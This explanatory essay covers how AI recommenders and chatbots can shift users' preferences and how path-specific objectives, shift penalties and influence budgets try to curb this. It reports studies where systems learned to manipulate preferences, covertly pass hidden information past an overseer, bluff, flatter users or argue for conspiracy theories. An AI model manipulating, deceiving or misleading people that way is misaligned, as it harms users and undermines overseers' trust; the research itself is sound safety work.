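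A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when influencing that variable is a way for it to gain reward. Suppose the variable is a user's opinions. E[U] is the expected reward under an optimal policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that gets as much reward as possible. O(d) is the opinions the user would have had after some other decision d, and E[U(O(d))] is the expected reward if the user held those opinions while everything else still followed from the actual decision. The incentive exists when E[U(O(d))] ≠ E[U] for every optimal policy.

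Suppose Karl's feed can show him either a mixture of videos or only farm videos. The mixture would get 10 clicks a day regardless of his interest in farms, which it would leave at 2 on some scale. Farm videos would raise his interest to 6 and get 3 clicks a day for each point of interest, or 18 in all, so the optimal policy is to show only farm videos. If his interest had stayed at 2, the same videos would have got only 6 clicks. The other 12 come from raising his interest, so the system has an instrumental control incentive over it.

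We can often tell without any numbers whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to the reward through that variable. Opinions that the user held before the decision aren't on such a path, because the system can't change them, even though it might get more clicks if they had been different. The user's later opinions are on one, so an incentive to influence them is possible, but whether it exists and how strong it is depend on the numbers.

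Having an incentive in this sense doesn't mean that the system wants anything, or that it will learn to exploit the opportunity. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note that poor data or too little training may prevent it from doing so, and that an untrained system acting at random could behave manipulatively by chance. They conclude that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. But they expect incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, so removing them seems worthwhile.

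Everitt and colleagues propose doing this by changing the reward. Designers could train a separate model of what the user originally liked, and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. Changing the user's preferences would then bring no extra reward. But if the model learns from clicks that people made after months of seeing other posts, its predictions will already include the effects of those posts.

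### Ignoring part of an action's effect

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this idea into a general method. Because it is hard to write down which preferences a recommender should encourage, and it might be wrong to try, they aim to train a system that has no incentive to control preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the environment delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that designers can't easily specify a suitable reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily make it worse. They call the rest robust. Preferences and political beliefs are natural examples of delicate parts. The price of a share can also be delicate, because the law may forbid a trading system from moving it on purpose.

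A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen paths of a causal graph. Here it excludes paths through delicate variables, such as people's preferences. To score an action, the designers calculate the reward it would bring if those variables developed as they would have under a baseline action. People's preferences still affect the score, so the system can learn to give them what they like. But it gets no credit for changing those preferences, either directly or indirectly, such as through the time people spend on the app.

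If the baseline for Karl is the mixture of videos, the designers hold his interest at 2. Farm videos then score 6 and the mixture still scores 10, so training now favours the mixture.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the baseline:

- A policy baseline uses the preferences that people would develop if some trustworthy policy chose the recommendations.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how preferences tend to develop, based on the current situation.
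- A fixed state assumes that preferences stay as they are.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of how people would develop under the other policy. The other two are rougher substitutes. Whichever baseline designers choose, it must not depend on the action they are scoring, since that would bring the incentive back. Everitt and colleagues propose modelling the user's original preferences as a fixed state.

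The choice can reverse the result. Suppose a friend of Karl's is about to move to the country, and Karl's interest in farms would rise to 4 even with the mixed feed. A policy baseline that included this change would give farm videos a score of 12, which is higher than the mixture's. A fixed state would still give them 6. Both scores are calculated correctly, so choosing between them means deciding whether the system may cater to an interest that Karl doesn't have yet but would soon acquire anyway.

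### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first test the method in a simple simulated world, where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes so much time that it earns a reward of only 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but opens the short path.

With ordinary training, the agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues then treat the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as if the person were still on the path. The short path now earns no reward even if the agent pushes the person away, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

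A penalty would also work here. With a penalty of 11 for barging, doing it and then taking the short path would bring a total of −1. But this penalty is easy to choose only because everybody knows that the agent shouldn't push people into rivers. To penalise bad changes in preferences, designers would first have to say which changes are bad.

The path-specific agent also adapts if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. In one version, the agent makes a random move 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. When that happens, it takes the short path because the way is now clear. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting a penalty of 11 for each accident. Farquhar and colleagues think we usually want a system to adapt like this. For instance, a recommender should notice if someone takes up sailing.

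The system would adapt in the same way to an interest that it had caused by accident. The general method starts the calculation for each new decision from the person's current preferences. If the feed has already raised Karl's interest to 6 as a side effect, a fixed state holds it at 6 from then on, and farm videos score 18. The system has no incentive to change him further, but it treats the interest it caused as if he had always had it.

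### A simulated recommender

The second test uses a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each of 2,000 steps, small neural networks receive a sample of users and choose a type of article for each one. A click earns a reward of 1. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often in later samples. The simulation also assumes that users become more interested in whatever they see.

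Every 10 steps, a procedure called population-based training copies the most successful networks and discards the least successful. Krueger and colleagues found that this selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further for the same level of performance. A network can be selected because its earlier recommendations made its users easier to predict.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as robust, on the assumption that a recommender may win loyalty by giving good service. They used path-specific scores to select the networks. For the fixed state, they held preferences at their starting values. For the policy baseline, they simulated how preferences would have changed with random articles. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user came to like their favourite type of article slightly more at every step.

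Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before, loyalty changed at much the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, called context swapping, which moves the networks to different groups of users at every step. A network that changes its users is then less likely to benefit from the change. When Farquhar and colleagues tested context swapping, it slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end. Swapping made the recommendations more accurate, and accurate networks show people the same topics more often.

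Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. No change to a system's incentives could prevent that drift. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that some of the drift under ordinary training came from selecting networks that benefited from it, and that a path-specific objective can remove this part without giving up much. It doesn't show how large that part is for real users, since Krueger and colleagues chose the rules by which the simulated users change.

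### Changing people without an incentive to

Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variables are stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a variable that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. But they know of no general way to prove stability, and their simulated users are not stable.

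Karl may lack it too. Suppose the mixture of videos would get only 5 clicks a day instead of 10. Farm videos would then get more clicks, 6 to 5, even with his interest held at 2. The feed would show them because he already likes them a little, and his interest would still rise to 6. A feed without any incentive to change Karl could therefore have produced the same winter. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, in which the content that best suits someone's present outlook also happens to radicalise them.

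According to Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, a system trained with a penalty on how far preferences move tries to avoid influencing people. A system trained with a path-specific objective has no aim of influencing them, so it has no reason to stop Karl from developing new interests. Ward and colleagues accept that it also does nothing about echo chambers, which can form without any incentive to create them.

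### What would Karl have clicked on?

To calculate a path-specific score, designers need to know what would happen in a situation that can't occur. Suppose farm videos make Karl spend more time on the app. The extra time gives him more chances to click, and those clicks should count because time on the app isn't delicate. The extra time also strengthens his interest in farms, which leads to further clicks that should not count. Designers therefore need to know how often he would click if he had spent the extra time on the app but his interest had developed as if he hadn't.

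No experiment can put the same user in both conditions. Comparing different users doesn't solve the problem, because everyone who spends the extra time is also exposed to its effect on their interests. Farquhar and colleagues report that experiments can't identify the path-specific effects they need, except for effects over a single time step. Designers can set each variable as they like in a simulation, but with real people they would have to assume how someone's responses in different conditions are related, or settle for estimates that may be inaccurate.

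Path-specific objectives also require the right graph. The graph would show a person's preferences and beliefs as separate variables, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that the boundary between them may be hard to draw. Karl's interest in farms depends partly on his belief that small farms make money. If the designers treat only his preferences as delicate, the system may still gain by maintaining that belief.

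As Farquhar and colleagues say, deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question. In the recommender simulation, they let the networks gain from users' loyalty. Someone worried about compulsive use might treat loyalty as delicate too. The mathematics would work equally well, and the system would then get no credit for making people come back more often.

### Are the baseline preferences a good guide?

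Even with a perfect simulation, it may be a mistake to judge actions by the preferences people would otherwise have had. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives, and treat path-specific objectives as similar to the one that evaluates actions by the preferences people would have without the system. That objective gives the right answer for Bob, because he would never want conspiracy theories without the system, so showing them to him always scores badly.

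A path-specific objective does worse in the case of Derek, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt from an example of Derek Parfit's. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would hate the life. Left alone, he would keep the ambition, so the objective favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there. The objective doesn't reward the system for changing his preferences, but it also doesn't count his misery afterwards.

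In another of their examples, a user enjoys clickbait at first, then becomes disillusioned with the service and gets less out of everything on it. Ordinary training over a long enough period would discourage clickbait, because the user's disillusionment would reduce later rewards. A system whose objective is based on the preferences the user would have had without clickbait would keep recommending it, because that objective ignores the disillusionment. Ignoring a system's effect on someone's attitudes can therefore remove a good reason for it to hold back, as well as a bad reason for it to interfere.

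The method also gives a system no credit for improving anyone's preferences. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applied path-specific objectives to deception in two small games and found a similar drawback in the second. In the first game, a player who is strong 90% of the time can bluff when weak to avoid an attack. The player learned to bluff under ordinary training, but learned to signal honestly when the researchers removed the path from its signal to the opponent's decision. In the second game, the player could earn rewards only by influencing what the other player did, and it learned nothing when the researchers removed that path.

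Sahbane and colleagues point out that the method rules out teaching and persuasion along with deception. The same is true when the method is applied to preferences. If an app for prospective farmers gave Ines honest accounts to study and she changed her mind, a path-specific objective would ignore that effect just as it ignores the effect of Karl's videos, whether or not either of them had reflected. This might be acceptable for a video feed, but it suits a tutor or a therapy chatbot poorly, because users want these systems to change them.

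Carroll, Foote and colleagues find faults in all eight objectives. The most cautious objective permits a policy only if every version of the person, before or after any change, would find it at least as good as having no system. This protects both Bob and Derek, but in many settings the only policy it permits is doing nothing.

### Developments since 2022

The nearest successor to the method shortens the period over which a system is trained to maximise reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They use the same kind of causal diagram to prove that such a system has an instrumental control incentive over the present state and reward, but not over later ones. A recommender trained this way would get no reward today for the clicks that Karl's new tastes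 might bring next month.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested their method on cheating, not on changes in preferences. In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them using only the rewritten text. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the information indirectly, by describing applicants of some nationalities more negatively. With the new method, it didn't. But the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer, and the method can't prevent single replies that flatter users to win their approval. Clickbait is also a problem, because it is rewarded immediately and does its damage later. The researchers intended the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of the time.

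*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences or beliefs, based on people's own views about such influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on whether language models can manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in public policy, finance and health. Such experiments can reveal harm that a system causes without having an incentive to cause it, which the graphical test would not detect.

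No published study seems to have tested path-specific objectives on the preferences of real users. Ward and colleagues suggest that researchers may first need to understand human agency better to tell whether a less manipulative algorithm has made anyone better off. A company could already try a rough version by holding its model of each user's tastes fixed for a month and rewarding only the clicks that this model predicts. At the end of the month, it would have to decide what to do about the tastes that had changed anyway.

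## Can the size of a change, or the person's verdict on it, show manipulation?

A company that finds its users' tastes have changed can estimate how far they moved from where they would otherwise have been, or it can ask the users whether they mind. Researchers have turned both approaches into criteria for AI systems. They are appealing because neither requires anyone to list good preferences first.

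### Distance from a baseline

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) assume that we don't know which preference changes are good, but that we may trust a few of them. They call these safe shifts and measure how far a recommender's effects depart from them. They think a large departure calls for investigation, though it doesn't prove manipulation.

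The crudest safe shift is no change at all. They prefer the "natural" shift, which would ideally be how preferences develop in somebody who can see and take in all the available content. Nobody can do that, so they instead use the preferences a user would develop if the recommender picked items at random.

In their model, a list of numbers u represents a person's preferences, another list x represents an item, and the product x·u is how much the person values that item. If s stands for the preferences the person would have after a safe shift, the distance is

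D = Σ E[x·u − x·s]

where the sum runs over time and x is whatever the person picks from the recommender's selection. The formula compares how much two versions of the same person value the same items. In the earlier example, farm videos got 18 clicks a day from Karl, but would have got only 6 if his interest in farms hadn't grown. If clicks measure value and random videos would have left his interest unchanged, the distance is 12 a day.

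D isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If Karl's feed also ended his interest in music, D would include his new interest in farm videos but not that loss, because he now sees only farm videos. D can even be negative, if a feed makes people dislike what it shows them. It is best at detecting the change that benefits a recommender most, people coming to like what it was going to show them anyway.

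Carroll, Dragan and colleagues then build the measure into training. They score a recommender by adding the value its items have for users now to the value the same items would have had under users' initial preferences and under their natural ones. With equal weights, farm videos score 18 + 6 + 6 = 30 a day for Karl. The mixed feed gets 10 clicks whatever his interest in farms, so it also scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Slightly more weight on the two baselines would favour the mixed feed. A path-specific objective would leave out the 18, so the system would choose the mixed feed without any change to the weights. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' method still rewards the system for changing Karl, but less than before.

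Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who drift towards preferences that they expect to be easy to satisfy. They also made some users more predictable than others, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving people towards the predictable preferences. A system trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the new objective, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, so engagement fell by about 30%. The system did nearly as well when it learned from a model's predictions of how users would change. However, the researchers deliberately built a simulation in which manipulation increases engagement, so the results don't indicate how often real recommenders need such a penalty.

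### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a fixed limit instead. They write θₜ for a person's preferences at time t, and compare what we should expect under the system's policy π with what we should expect under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here d is any suitable distance measure. The gaps Δ(t) must add up to no more than a budget B over the whole period, and no single gap may exceed a maximum δ. The baseline depends on the setting, and for a system that teaches, it might be a human tutor.

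Because the formula adds up the gap at every step, lasting changes use more of the budget than brief ones. If Karl's interest in farms stays 4 points above the baseline for ten weeks, it uses 40 points. A craze that reaches 20 points and disappears after a week uses only 20. This seems reasonable. Kanwal and Tran also intend δ to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the whole gap at time t, not the amount by which it has grown since the previous step. A system could therefore move someone to the limit in one step.

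The formula also compares averages. Suppose a feed is equally likely to make Karl love farms or hate them. His expected interest may be the same as it would have been without the feed, in which case Δ(t) is zero even though the feed is certain to change him. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of all the ways a person's attitudes might develop. They count any difference from what would happen if the system did nothing as influence. They also consider an objective that forbids all influence, which amounts to a budget of zero. In most of their examples, this objective permits the system only to do nothing.

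### Eight weeks of covert argument

Limiting the size of a change makes sense only if larger changes are generally worse, and a recent experiment gives a reason to doubt that they are. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. For eight weeks, one chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

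The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If we judged manipulation by the size of the change, the open conversation would count as about ten times as manipulative. But the people in that conversation could tell what the chatbot was trying to do and allow for it, while the people who received the covert arguments had no reason to be on their guard during the eight weeks. If either group has a complaint about how it was treated, it is surely the group that received the covert arguments, even though its opinions hardly moved.

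The experiment doesn't show that secrecy weakens arguments, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up and some participants may have met very few of its arguments. Covert influence can also be large. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an ebook with the help of either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them without telling participants. They report a large effect when the chatbot did the persuading.

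A large change may simply mean that people heard good evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories with a chatbot. When it gave only relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points on average, about as much as when it was told to persuade. Warning people that it would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. But bad evidence may also cause a large change. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it.

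The size of a change also depends on when we measure it and what we compare it with. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), only 36–42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later, so a change that exceeds a limit right after a conversation might be well within it a month later. An ordinary chatbot may also not be a neutral point of comparison. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with chatbots changed people's opinions even when the chatbots had no instructions to persuade.

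The size of a change in preferences can still help a company decide what to investigate. If one version of a feed changes a million people's preferences much more than another, the company should find out why. It then needs to check whether those people were given evidence and whether that evidence was true, because the size of the change doesn't show either.

### Which version of the person should judge?

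The alternative is to ask the people who changed, but they may give different answers before and after the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this by letting θ stand for everything that affects how a person evaluates an AI system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, which scores what happens as a person in that state would. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy for the system is best under the reward functions of all the states the person could reach.

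They give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget those instructions and order fast food. Suppose the assistant learned in training that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than continual encouragement does. It has soothed Alice's worries, and she is now happy with how she eats, though this would have horrified her when she made the original request.

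Counting only her later view would allow a system to do anything to her as long as she ended up approving. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers has a similar weakness, because a chatbot can raise its ratings by flattering people or hiding information from them. Counting only her original view has the opposite fault, which they call lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using such a system, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he then loses interest on his own, it will try to convert him back.

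We could instead score each moment by what the person wants at that moment, as engagement-based recommenders roughly do. This objective favoured converting Bob. For a simple class of cases with two reward functions, Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the person if doing so raises the average reward in the long run.

The most cautious option is to require approval from every state. If π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and EU(π) is the total reward that someone in state θ would expect from policy π, the requirement is

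EU(π) ≥ EU(π₀) for every θ the person could reach

Doing nothing always passes, because it is exactly as good as itself. Any other policy fails if even one possible version of the person judges it worse than doing nothing. Bob's original self rejects any policy that would show him even one conspiracy theory, so such a policy fails even if his converted self approves of it.

The requirement becomes stricter as systems become more capable of changing people, because it counts every version of a person that any policy could produce, even a policy nobody would use. Suppose a maths app could turn Ines into someone who despises maths. That imaginary Ines would presumably rather have no lessons, so the app isn't allowed to teach the real Ines. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that if a system can't do anything that every version of a person would accept, developers should ask whether to build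 it. This is sensible advice about a feed full of conspiracy theories but seems excessive for a maths app.

They also point out that the same model can fit different stories. Suppose Bob's numbers describe an exercise class, which he hates the first time and loves from then on. The mathematics is unchanged, but most people would now be less troubled by a system that got him to go. So we can't tell from the reward functions which of Bob's verdicts to trust. We would need to know something about how he came to change his mind, which the numbers don't include.

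### Coherence and later approval

Kanwal and Tran don't try to choose one version of the person. They set several conditions on how someone's preferences may develop while using a system. One of these, inner coherence, relies on a distinction between four layers of preference, which are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. At each time t, D(t) measures how much the layers disagree about what to do, and the total must stay within a tolerance ε:

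Σ γᵗ D(t) ≤ ε

The factor γ is at most 1 and can give less weight to conflict in the distant future. In one of their examples, someone works longer hours to support their family and then hardly sees them. A good system might help this person rethink the job so that it serves the family again.

But a system could remove the same conflict by making the person care less about the family, which is the problem of planted endorsement again. The formula also counts conflict that the system did not cause. Frankfurt's unwilling addict might exceed the limit before he had used any system. Honest information, such as what Ines got from her cousin, can also make conflict worse, at least for a while.

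Another condition, reflective endorsement, concerns how people judge the whole course of events afterwards. Let τ be everything that happened up to time T, and θ_T the person's preferences at T. The condition is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D is now high if the person, judging by θ_T, would have preferred some other course that was readily available. This protects people from systems that please them today and leave them full of regret. But the judge is the person as they are at the end, after the system has had all the time up to T to influence them. A system can meet the condition by treating Karl well or by turning him into somebody who approves of how it treated him. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require approval over a longer period instead of at one moment, but this would help only if the change wore off.

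They don't expect this condition to work alone. A small influence budget keeps the Karl who judges at the end similar to the Karl who would have existed without the feed. The protection then comes from the budget, so a poor baseline weakens it. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable for someone already heading into addiction.

Kanwal and Tran's condition of epistemic integrity is more promising for cases like Karl's. It forbids a system to increase the expected factual error in beliefs that influence preferences. The neighbour's forged accounts would break this rule however pleased Karl was with his farm, and so would a feed whose omissions made him overestimate what small farms earn. The rule would allow an honest lesson in compound interest, however much it changed Ines's plans. But it doesn't cover influence that works without false beliefs, such as the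 fondness that comes from seeing something every day. Their remaining condition requires a system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

### What people approve of

Evidence from real conversations suggests that a person's approval is a poor safeguard, at least in the short term. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The study covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and used Claude models to classify them to protect privacy.

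They define a value judgement as distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's own values. A transcript rarely shows what those values are, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion, by rating how far users left moral judgements to the chatbot. At the lowest level, the chatbot helps users work out what they value. At the moderate level, users regularly treat it as the arbiter of right and wrong, for instance by asking it whether they are good people. At the severe level, they systematically rely on it for moral judgement. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, though this is a fairly lenient check on a scale with only four levels.

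Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for distorted value judgements. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users, for example, had sent messages that Claude drafted and later felt the words weren't theirs. The researchers detected no distorted value judgements. They warn that their figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

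People regret a value judgement only if they still hold enough of their old values to object to it. If a chatbot had changed someone's values thoroughly, that person would feel no regret, so looking for regret would not reveal the change. The result is therefore consistent with a chatbot that leaves people's values alone and with one that changes them thoroughly. A single conversation is also too short to reveal a change that takes months, like Karl's.

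Sharma and colleagues looked at the feedback users had submitted on such conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. People who bother to rate a conversation may not be typical, and a rating given on the spot isn't a considered verdict. Still, a company that trained its system on these ratings would push it towards conversations like these. Similarly, in experiments by Costello and colleagues, people whom the chatbot had argued towards a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than did people whom it had argued out of one.

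Sharma and colleagues also suggest that many people may give these ratings because they have a robust wish to defer. If so, some of them may be no less autonomous than someone who takes a trusted friend's advice. The ratings can't distinguish these users from less autonomous ones, because both groups give the same rating.

### Preferences about being changed

People can also have views about how their preferences should form. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these preference-change preferences and distinguish them from meta-preferences, which, like Frankfurt's higher-order desires, concern what one's preferences should be. Karl is glad to want a farm, so his meta-preferences are satisfied, but he might still object to having wants that arose because a program detected where his eyes lingered.

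This resembles Christman's test, except that Christman asks how people would react to the history of a value, while preference-change preferences are ones they already have. A company can therefore ask about them before it changes anyone's preferences, and the answers can apply to influences the person will never find out about.

Franklin and colleagues don't rely only on the person's own verdict. They cite Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences, and Cass Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They conclude that we have strong reason to prefer processes that aren't manipulative and that serve our interests and goals. But what people have reason to prefer may differ from what they do prefer. If Karl really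 doesn't mind subliminal messages, a system that follows his wishes would be allowed to use them, but one that follows Sunstein's standard would not.

Formal models would need to change to account for such preferences. In the model of Carroll, Foote and colleagues, people evaluate what a system does, but they can't directly evaluate a move from one set of preferences to another. The researchers suggest adding such evaluations, which would let Alice object to becoming someone who doesn't worry about her health. But if Ines and Karl had shared the same initial and final preferences, they would have made the same move, so the model would also need to record what happened in between.

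Preference-change preferences can be manipulated too. Just as a manipulator could give Karl a settled indifference to where his desires come from, a feed could gradually get him used to being steered. The way a company asks may also influence the answer. More people would probably agree to "recommendations that adapt to you" than to a program that learns what they can't look away from. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For instance, people like a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same.

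A company could reduce the problem by describing the feed plainly and recording people's answers before they start using it, because the feed can't have influenced those answers. But this risks lock-in again. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and Alice's instruction to refuse all her future requests shows how oppressive an old answer can become. A compromise would let people withdraw an instruction only after some time away from the system. A few weeks without the feed might be long enough for a passing enthusiasm to fade, but if Karl had stopped minding months ago, it might not be long enough for him to start minding again.

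## Which theory of autonomy do causal-graph criteria fit?

A designer who wants to limit how a feed changes people draws a causal graph and decides which arrows should count. To find out how far this task overlaps with the philosophical question of what makes an attitude someone's own, we can restate each theory of autonomy as a condition on the same causal model.

### Each theory as a condition on a graph

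In the graph of Karl's winter, the material he sees (M) affects the strength of his preference (P) both directly and through reflection (R). N is his whole mind as it is now, including P, his attitude to P, and how P fits with everything else he wants. According to a structural theory, whether his preference is autonomous depends only on N, regardless of whether M influenced P directly or through R.

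The graph should not include a variable for whether the preference is autonomous, because "autonomous" is a verdict on the model, not an effect within it. The theories disagree about which parts of the model matter to that verdict, and adding the variable would misrepresent their dispute. If its only arrow came from N, we would have assumed a structural theory. If another came from M, historical theorists would seem to believe that last winter's videos can affect Karl today without going through his present mind. They can instead agree that his past affects what he does next only through the state it left him in, and still hold that the past matters to whether his preference is autonomous. Similarly, a burn is a sunburn because the sun caused it, but the sun doesn't also cause a second event in which the burn becomes a sunburn.

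For a bypassing theory, the path matters. Let m be the videos Karl saw, m₀ a baseline such as the mixed feed, and R(m₀) the reflection he would have done with the mixed feed. The strictest version of the condition is

P(m, R(m₀)) = P(m₀)

This means the videos could change his preference only by changing his reflection. The numerical model in the first section fails this condition, because raising M there still raises P when we hold R fixed.

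Mele's 1995 account is more lenient because it adds conditions about other parts of the graph. Roughly, Karl can shed the preference if a later intervention that made him judge the farm a bad idea would lower P. Whether he arranged the bypassing himself depends on what is upstream of M. For example, when a smoker asks for hypnosis, an arrow runs from her own decision to the treatment.

Christman's test needs one variable for what Karl believes about how his wish arose (K) and another for whether he is alienated from it. We set K to an adequate account of his winter, make sure that nothing distorts his reflection, and see whether he becomes alienated from the wish. The test is counterfactual, so nobody has to carry out this intervention. It is also historical, because the right value for K depends on what happened. Two people with identical minds but different pasts would learn different things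 and might react differently. Karl's past would make no difference to the result only if he were firmly indifferent to where his desires come from, so that he would react the same way to every possible past.

Deery and Nahmias apply causal sourcehood to actions, but we can extend it to preferences. We would then ask whether the decision of whoever controls the system holds P in place, by whatever path, more firmly than Karl's own psychology does. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a related view of Gideon Yaffe's, on which manipulators take away freedom by tracking their victims. If a victim starts to develop in another direction, the manipulator brings them back, so the victim has fewer possible lives than someone shaped in the same way by misfortune alone.

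### Four ways to run a feed

The following invented example gives the theories something to disagree about. A feed's reward is the strength of a user's preference for farm life (P) plus the quality of its service (S), which includes things like fast searches and few adverts. It can do one of four things:

- **Neutral:** it shows mixed videos and leaves the preference at 2.
- **Reasons:** it shows honest accounts of farm life, which the user thinks over and finds convincing.
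- **Conditioning:** it pairs farm clips with music the user already loves, until farms appeal to them without the music.
- **Exposure:** it improves its service, and as a side effect the user sees farm clips more often and grows fond of them.

To cut a path, the designers calculate the reward as if the preference had stayed at its neutral level of 2. They can do this for every change in preference or only for changes that bypass reflection.

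| Action | P | S | Ordinary reward | Every preference path cut | Only bypassing paths cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasons | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Conditioning | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Exposure | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Under the ordinary reward, the feed earns the same amount by giving reasons as by conditioning. If the designers cut every path that runs through the user's preferences, exposure becomes the best action. If they cut only the paths that bypass the user's reasoning, the best action is to give reasons.

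To compare these scores with the theories, we need to know more about the users. Suppose that giving reasons and conditioning produce exactly the same mind, with the same endorsement and the same inability to give up the wish. A user who has merely grown fond of farms could lose the fondness after a wet weekend on one. Suppose also that the feed will keep adjusting its reasons or its conditioning until P reaches 6, but that it pays no attention to P when it improves its service. The theories then answer the question of whether the resulting preference is the user's own as follows:

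| Action | Structural theory | Bypassing theory | Christman's test | Causal sourcehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Conditioning | Yes | No | Only if the user would accept it | No |
| Exposure | Yes | Yes, since they could lose it | Probably | Yes |

With only the bypassing paths cut, conditioning is the only action that scores worse than neutral, which matches the bypassing column. With every preference path cut, giving reasons and conditioning both score worse than neutral, which matches the sourcehood column.

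The match depends partly on the numbers, because cutting a path removes a reward without forbidding anything. If conditioning came with excellent service, say S = 7, it would score 9 under either method and the feed would choose it. A bypassing theorist would still object just as much to the resulting preference.

### Are path criteria historical?

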